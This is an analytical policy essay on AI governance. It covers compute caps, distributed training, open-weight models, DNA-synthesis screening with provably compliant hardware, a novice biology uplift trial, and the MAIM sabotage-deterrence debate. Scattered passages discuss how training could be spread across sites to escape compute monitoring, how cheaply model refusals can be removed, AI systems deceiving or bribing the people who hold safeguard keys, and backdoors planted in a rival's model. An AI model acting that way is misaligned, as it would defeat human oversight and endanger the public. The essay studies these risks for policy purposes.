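Someone with a weaker model can partly compensate by letting it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. On those tasks, a reasoning model trained with $10^{25}$ operations might therefore match an older kind of model trained with $10^{26}$.

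*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run by spending 10 to 100 times more on training it. If the reverse is also true, which it may not be, a user could make up for 10 to 100 times less training by spending 10 times as much on each answer. This would often be affordable. Scher cites a study in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success, and a tenfold increase would raise that to about $240. The commenter replied that running costs still matter for the hardest tasks.

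Aguirre would also limit a system's speed to $10^{20}$ operations a second. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that limit, so it would not affect a criminal with one server.

### Training spread over many sites

Governments can find a large training run because it needs so many chips in one place. The chips normally exchange their adjustments to the weights every few seconds, which requires very fast links. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, a full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 27 minutes, so two distant sites couldn't do it every few seconds. But if each site trained alone for a day before they combined their results, the exchange would add only about 2% to the time. Their copies of the model would diverge in the meantime, which can make training less efficient, and it is unclear how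 well this would work for a leading model.

Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so chips that counted their operations could still enforce a cap. Splitting mainly helps people whose chips nobody is monitoring, and it gets easier as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Training with $10^{26}$ operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100s, which would be hard to spread out without being noticed. Training with $10^{24}$ operations takes about 320, which could fit in twenty buildings with two ordinary servers in each. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

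### Models that are already public

A cap on new training does not affect model weights that people have already downloaded. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers. Gomes also points out that European law presumes a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, while removing a model's refusals takes a negligible number.

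Released models can also become more dangerous after a cap takes effect. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times, and people could apply some of these improvements to weights released before the cap.

### The interval before others catch up

A capability that will eventually become cheap is expensive at first, which gives society some time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with two effects of improved efficiency: more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The cost of training one kind of image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but by then the companies that could spend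 millions were training better models.

The biggest spenders should therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first. If they notice it and warn others, governments can use the time before less well-funded groups catch up (the UK AI Security Institute's "adaptation buffer") to strengthen defences. The length of this buffer depends on budgets and the price of computing as well as on algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times more computing each year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then catch up in about 3.4 years, or 1.5 years at Scher's median rate.

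The interval disappears if the leader publishes the weights or a thief takes them. It is also wasted if the leader doesn't test for the dangerous ability. Some dangerous tools may never need much computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about $10^{20}$ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised tool for designing pathogens might need similarly little, in which case a cap on large training runs would not prevent it.

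### Is non-proliferation the wrong goal?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make new diseases, and that society isn't ready. But she doesn't think governments should try to keep such AI from malicious people indefinitely. She argues that limits on compute suit "frontier targets", such as the largest training runs at any given time. Misuse is instead a "fixed-capability target", because the ability to help a novice make smallpox remains dangerous even when more advanced AI exists.

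Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. She writes that an AI task that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. The table above suggests that it would take longer before someone could train a model for that task at home, but an attacker who can download one doesn't need to train it.

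Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Supporters of a cap can reply that some defences take years to build, so extra time could save many lives. Suppose a country needs five years to prepare for engineered diseases and the dangerous capability spreads after one. The country would be exposed for four years, and a cap that delayed the spread by two years would cut that to two. Software companies can repair some flaws in weeks, so the same delay would help less against attacks that exploit them. If an attack remained much easier than any defence, the delay would only postpone the harm. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict such capabilities early. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, also expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary.

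Toner concedes much of this. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and thinks many advocates of non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two. She also warns that her own strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, and doesn't offer it as an answer to loss of control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should plan for the controls to end. The efficiency estimates support her on that point, though they also suggest that a cap could provide a useful delay of a year or more if it took effect before anyone released the weights.

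### Restricting research on algorithms

If better algorithms make the cap on computing power less effective, governments could try to stop people from developing them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists several ways to do so. Governments could track where important researchers live and work, ban particular lines of research, and monitor researchers' computers. Developers could also instruct AI models not to help with such research, but this would work only if the models followed the instruction.

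Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of researchers as technically ready, but think that banning lines of research or monitoring computers would take significant effort. Their ratings don't cover whether scientists or voters would accept these measures. Officials would also have to define the forbidden research. A ban on new model designs would miss much of the progress if, as Epoch AI suspects, a large part of it comes from better training data. Small experiments need few chips, and a researcher who has learned a useful technique can take it to another country in memory.

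Barnett and colleagues suggest that a halt to making new AI chips could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without restrictions on research. That seems optimistic. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, existing chips could do the work of about 59,000 times as many chips today, so the claim holds only if progress slows sharply once compute stops growing.

They hope that any regime could exempt consumer computers. But if dangerous models had already spread, or needed very little compute, governments might have to limit sales of gaming GPUs or monitor the people who own them. Barnett and colleagues give the technology for this their lowest readiness rating.

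## Can harm be stopped at the point where it becomes physical?

A computer program can't poison or infect anyone until something outside the computer acts on its output. A pump has to move, a supplier has to deliver DNA, or a person has to open a door. If guards and locks prevent that step, it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a jailbroken model, an open-weight model or no AI, or whether an AI system was pursuing its own aims. Better algorithms weaken limits on computing power, but they don't remove the need for DNA to build a virus. This is probably the best argument for physical control. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on it when they write that the computations of advanced AI are "only dangerous for us when they lead to harmful actions in the world".

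### Devices that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro call hardware that runs only programs with a proof "provably compliant hardware", and they call the programs "proof-carrying code". To control other machines, they add provable contracts, which set conditions for a device to act. Secure hardware checks these conditions before the device may act. Provable contracts extend the "smart contracts" used with cryptocurrencies, in which software releases a payment only when agreed conditions hold.

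They want DNA synthesisers that won't operate without a proof of safety, but they don't work out a design. One built from their parts might work like this:

1. A researcher sends the machine a sequence, with a permit that a licensing body has signed for that sequence and that machine.
2. A sealed chip checks the signature and confirms that the permit matches the sequence, so nobody can use a permit for harmless DNA to make something else.
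3. The chip checks a proof that the sequence meets the machine's specification, for example that no stretch of 50 bases (the letters of DNA) matches a list of dangerous sequences.
4. The chip switches on the pumps that deliver the chemicals.
5. If somebody opens the case, the chip erases its secret keys and the machine stops working.

A computer can easily make the comparison with the list. A gene of 3,000 bases contains 2,951 overlapping stretches of 50 bases. There are $4^{50}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible stretches of that length, so unrelated sequences will hardly ever match by chance. False alarms come mostly from harmless organisms that share some DNA with dangerous relatives.

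Unlike the permit, which shows that somebody approved the job, the proof shows that the job meets the rule, whoever approved it. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs partly because they expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who hold the keys. The rules could change only under a "meta-contract", which might specify a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that some devices destroy dangerous chemicals or germs when they detect an intruder. They admit that this gives attackers a new way to cause trouble, since setting off a laboratory's sensors would be enough to put it out of action.

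Locking the synthesiser is much easier than proving things about the AI system that designed the sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are generally too messy for such proofs. They expect that safe AI programs will mostly be conventional code, produced by other AI systems that translate what the networks learned. Locking the synthesiser doesn't depend on this very ambitious research programme, because the synthesiser's chip can check a sequence even if nobody understands the system that designed it.

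They want a proof rather than thorough testing because they assume a very capable opponent. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement doesn't follow from a set of assumptions, there is some situation in which the assumptions hold and the statement is false. So if a device can't be proved safe, the assumptions allow some situation in which it is unsafe, and a clever enough AI might find it. This seems right, but the assumptions also have to be true of the actual device. A proof that the pumps stay off until the chip sends a signal may assume that nobody connects them to another power supply.

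### Do the proofs describe the real world?

This gap between a description and the world is the main objection in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by flaws in the onboard software. They proved nothing about the landing or about whether a transistor would break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Self-driving cars also lack a proof that they won't crash, though such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

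The effects of DNA are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks scientists would have to simulate a new virus in a human body over several years to predict precisely how it would affect people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same detail would take about a million times as much. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

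A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he was attacking a stronger claim than the one being made. Dalrymple and colleagues, who defend a related approach, gave the example of synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list and a way to compare sequences, not a model of the human body. But Dickson also quotes them as wanting proof that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. His objection to that much broader claim seems sound.

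Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but not with his conclusions. He argued that physicists already have complete laws for everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He said engineers don't have to prove things about arbitrary machines, because they can design a machine to make the proof manageable. Few engineers use proofs today, but he expected that to change as AI made them much easier to write. Another participant answered that the basic laws are little help in practice. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, he said, and nobody could use quantum theory alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

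Omohundro's point about design is persuasive for locks and software, which people can simplify, but nobody designed the human body to be easy to model. His immediate aim was also narrower than some of the paper's examples suggest. He wanted to start with machine-readable versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Such rules are much easier to write than a definition of "harmless", but they cover only the dangers their writers thought of. For the synthesiser, a proof could show that the machine follows its list but not that the list is complete, however good AI became at proving theorems.

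### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers already carry out a simpler version of this check. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A computer can do the comparison, but somebody has to judge whether the customer is honest.

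For most of its history, screening has been voluntary. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of research funding, and reversed that requirement in 2025. Gammack complains that under the voluntary system, suppliers who skip the checks may win the orders that careful ones delay or refuse.

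On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers' identities, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 bases or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

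The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is the closest current rules come to a synthesiser that won't run without a permit. The policy relies on NIST's staff, who will try to get dangerous orders past the screeners, rather than on a mathematical proof.

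The policy doesn't bind laboratories without federal funding, so suppliers who serve only those laboratories have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration can also revise it, because it is an executive policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises further criticisms that specialists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but objects that it exempts short sequences, which a buyer could order from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only new machines, and that manufacturers don't have to buy back the many already in use. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doesn't know whether NIST will get the money to do its part.

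The list of dangerous sequences also has limits. Research published in *Science* in 2025 found that screening software needed repairs to deal with dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders from all customers. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter published by GEN (2026). Major American suppliers have endorsed such legislation, so DNA screening has the support of the companies at the chokepoint, which chip controls largely lack. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening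 to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) proposes targets for 2030 under which more than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, suppose that exactly 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A randomly chosen supplier would then have a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous order. Someone who tried five suppliers would have about an 81% chance of getting the DNA from at least one, but the suppliers would flag an average of 3.6 of the five orders.

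A persistent buyer might still get DNA despite screening at that level, but repeated attempts would be risky if suppliers reported the orders they refused and the police followed them up. Screening would then work partly by deterrence, which is more effective when buyers can't tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave some doubt about this.

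### Can a novice do the laboratory work?

Someone who obtains the DNA still has to turn it into a working virus. The laboratory skill this requires has been a barrier in the past, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons despite its money and equipment. AI might lower this barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in the largest public trial of its kind.

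Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The tasks simulated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

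The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

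There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, which put the benefit at about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks.

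In the UK AI Security Institute's study, AI greatly improved novices' written instructions, so the models seem to have been more useful for planning the work than for doing it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys hand skills better than text. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, which cites an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do.

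The trial doesn't show how well controls on materials work, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. A novice outside the trial would have to obtain all of this, probably under some scrutiny. The difficulty of the work also protects the public, but nobody can guard it like a stock of plutonium, and the work could become easier as AI advice improves or as machines take over more of the handling.

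### Attacks that need no special materials

Many harms have no physical step that a guard could watch. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they needed only computers and a way to reach the company's systems, not special materials. An attacker can work from another country on ordinary hardware, and nothing is physically missing after data is copied.

Physical measures can still limit the damage at the target. A power plant can have a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of the control software, or controls that aren't connected to the internet. Such measures could prevent an explosion, but they are less useful for protecting a hospital's patient records, because doctors need to reach those over a network.

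Tegmark and Omohundro would protect computers with software that provably admits nobody without valid credentials. Like a physical lock, this software would work whatever the attacker wanted. It is among their more plausible ideas because a program consists of symbols, so Dickson's objection that proofs apply only to symbols has less force. But Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort that went into proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core, as "gargantuan", and they expect to need AI to repeat it on a large scale.

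Proving that a program resists attack is also easier than proving that it won't attack anything else. A participant in the debate with Dickson gave the example of a program that sends a series of normal requests to a remote server and happens to trigger an unknown flaw. Ruling this out in advance would require a full description of every server the program might contact. Provable software therefore looks more promising for defending targets than for restraining attackers.

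Secure software doesn't prevent fraud in which a thief tricks an authorized user. If a thief imitates a chief executive's voice and an accountant sends the money, the bank's computers have carried out a valid order. A bank can delay large payments, and a company can require staff to call back on a known number. These procedures may work well, but they depend on people following them even when the caller sounds like their boss, angry and in a hurry.

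Persuasion is harder still to guard against, because the harmful act may be a vote or a purchase that the person is entitled to make. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proof that a human is behind each social-media account. That could stop one operator from posing as thousands of people, but a real person could still post whatever an AI system wrote. Dickson doubts that anyone could write a formal rule against misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

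Persuasion also threatens the controls on physical things, because an AI system could deceive the people who run them instead of defeating the technical safeguards. The synthesiser's chip will accept any permit that the licensing body signs, and a DNA supplier may accept a customer with a convincing story. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace human discretion with fixed conditions where they can, but vaccine researchers need some of the sequences on the list, and somebody has to decide who those researchers are.

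## Would the threat of sabotage deter a dangerous AI project?

A government that cannot restrict or inspect a rival's chips could still threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a national strategy around this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

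The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons or defences that made other states' nuclear arsenals useless. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its owners to control it. They can also do so, at least for now, because leading projects depend on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips.

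The step they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A lead of a few months might then grow into an overwhelming one. Rivals who saw this coming could respond in stages:

1. They spy on the project.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run.
3. They attack it openly through computer networks.
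4. They strike the data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. They threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which could mean a wider war.

Starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed presenting the idea, predicts only that it will become the default, which is easier to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way so far.

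### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Enough of its weapons would survive, on submarines for example, to strike back. Since attacking first would be suicidal, neither side has much reason to do it.

MAIM relies on prevention, so the saboteur acts before the rival has finished. Mazarr objects that MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to get away with one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two arrangements differ and say the comparison was only a teaching aid. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They also point out that it doesn't require a surviving arsenal, or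 even proof of who carried out the sabotage, since a government may give up on a project it expects to fail, whoever is responsible.

That is fair, but losing a project is a much smaller penalty than losing a country. A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose a state gains $G$ if its project succeeds and loses $L$ if a rival sabotages it, and sabotage succeeds with probability $q$. If staying out of the race is worth zero, racing is worth

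$$(1-q)G - qL$$

on average. The state does better to stay out when this is negative, which means

$$q > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With $G = 9$ and $L = 1$, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the project. If the loss were 9,000, as it might be in a nuclear war, a probability of about 0.1% would be enough. Mutual assured destruction can therefore work even when it is very doubtful that the threat would be carried out, but MAIM can't unless the saboteur threatens much more than the project.

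Staying out probably isn't free, either. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published an early critique of MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting a programme costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. If staying out costs $H$, the condition becomes

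$$q > \frac{G+H}{G+L}$$

When $H$ equals $L$, the right-hand side is 1, and no threat of sabotage can deter the state however reliable it is.

A defender of MAIM could answer that $H$ shrinks if the rival also stops, because halting then no longer means falling behind. This is the "mutual" part of MAIM, and it works only if each side can see that the other has stopped. The defender could also answer that the saboteur can raise $L$ by threatening other things the state values. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes it not worth doing even if it succeeds. The essay predicts that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. In that case, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

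*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related comparison. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $I$ is an upfront cost, $\pi$ is the chance of disarming the enemy, and $D$ is the damage if the enemy retaliates. With $I = 1$ and $\pi = 0.5$, raising $D$ from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 102 to 1,002. In its model of an AI race, the cost of disaster has no effect on the decision, because a state that waits is just as exposed to a disaster that its rival causes. This is a stark assumption, since waiting does help if it persuades the rival to wait. But it explains why fear of catastrophe may not slow anyone down, and why Hendrycks and his co-authors want to add a penalty that falls only on those who race.

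### Could a rival tell when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a missile launch, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. A model meant for ordinary programming may also turn out to be better at AI research, and a foreign government would have to learn this through spies.

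Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a red line, at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

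These examples only partly support the case for MAIM. Both governments would recognise a blackout or an aircraft over the border, even if they disagreed about the right response. But because research becomes automated gradually, two honest governments could disagree about whether a project had crossed the line.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes how spies could see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to build superintelligence. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Because missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government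 may attack on weak evidence. It has even more reason to attack first if it believes its rival is reasoning the same way.

If a recursion took only days, saboteurs might have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if the recursion proved faster. Delaney thinks MAIM is most likely to work if takeoff lasts months or years, because China might notice a much faster takeoff too late, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

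Inspectors, or chips that report their own use, could make it easier to tell when a project has crossed the line. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept such measures. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with vague threats and clarify them through continuing talks. This seems possible, but the early period would then be the most dangerous.

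Arnold warns that a spy who watches a project can also steal from it, which could speed up the race. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but it leaves two states with the dangerous model instead of one and does nothing to prevent loss of control.

### Would the sabotage work?

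Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and keep saved copies, so MIRI expects that a developer whose run was sabotaged could go back to an earlier copy and lose only some time. A program designed to destroy chips would have to work on different hardware at different companies, and operators who noticed it could turn off the power. In the two tabletop exercises that the essay draws on, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. This is a very small sample of people playing a game.

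States could also hide their projects, bury them or spread them over many sites. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, that most laboratories have very poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money, which would slow it down.

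The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Disrupting one giant training run might require hitting only a handful of buildings, while destroying a country's ability to develop AI would require hitting hundreds, as well as destroying every copy of the weights. Disrupting individual runs is enough for MAIM as long as the most dangerous work is concentrated in a few places. As training becomes more efficient and easier to spread out, MAIM comes to depend on destroying the country's ability to develop AI.

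Delaney mentions a subtler kind of sabotage. China might insert a backdoor into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then hesitate to use the model in weapons or military planning. This would work by making the owners doubt the model's alignment, without damaging any chips.

Better security could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only ballistic attacks would remain a threat. A state that favours MAIM therefore has a reason to leave its own projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists steps that would follow, such as building data centres in remote places and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. But a foreign thief indifferent to stability could use the same weaknesses to steal the weights. Hendrycks et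 al. also call for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, which weak security would make harder.

### Who would dare to strike?

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that the threat of American retaliation could deter saboteurs. China's leaders might well prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. Most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

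Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, and that governments will see sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. Delaney grants that strategic thinking can change quickly, but it may not change before the decision has to be made.

The RAND critique predicted that intense mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr quotes it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from racing towards superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that agreed stages of escalation and better communication would reduce it. They are right that governments could panic even without a doctrine of preventive attack. But such a doctrine gives each side's armed forces a reason to prepare these attacks, and the other side will see the preparations.

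Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| Given that, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| Given both, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the last two affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. A 25% chance is high enough for governments to plan for.

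Some of the RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep their capabilities close, and harden their societies against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend data centres. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening of data centres as a sign of hostile intentions.

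The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers one country total control. If he is right, no single advance would be worth starting a war to prevent. But if recursive AI improvement could turn a short lead into dominance, promises of restraint would be very hard to keep. His plan also does little to stop a country from building a misaligned system, beyond its general support for work on alignment and control. MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or gathers them in large data centres. Factories are easier to monitor than algorithms, but states would be more reluctant to accept these limits because they would also deny them many of the benefits of AI.

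### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, mostly nuclear ones. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme ten years after the raid.

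Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that the Iraqis had wanted the reactor for know-how rather than plutonium, and that their effort was far more determined after the raid. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the raid as an example of a "preventive war paradox", in which a military success makes the attacker less safe in the long run. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got without the raid, and forcing it onto a slower route may have mattered a good deal, since the Gulf War began before Iraq had built a bomb.

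The brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A country with little nuclear industry may find it too expensive to start again, but one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a weapon. If the same holds for AI, strikes would be least effective against the United States and China, the countries MAIM is mainly about, because they have the engineers and the money to rebuild.

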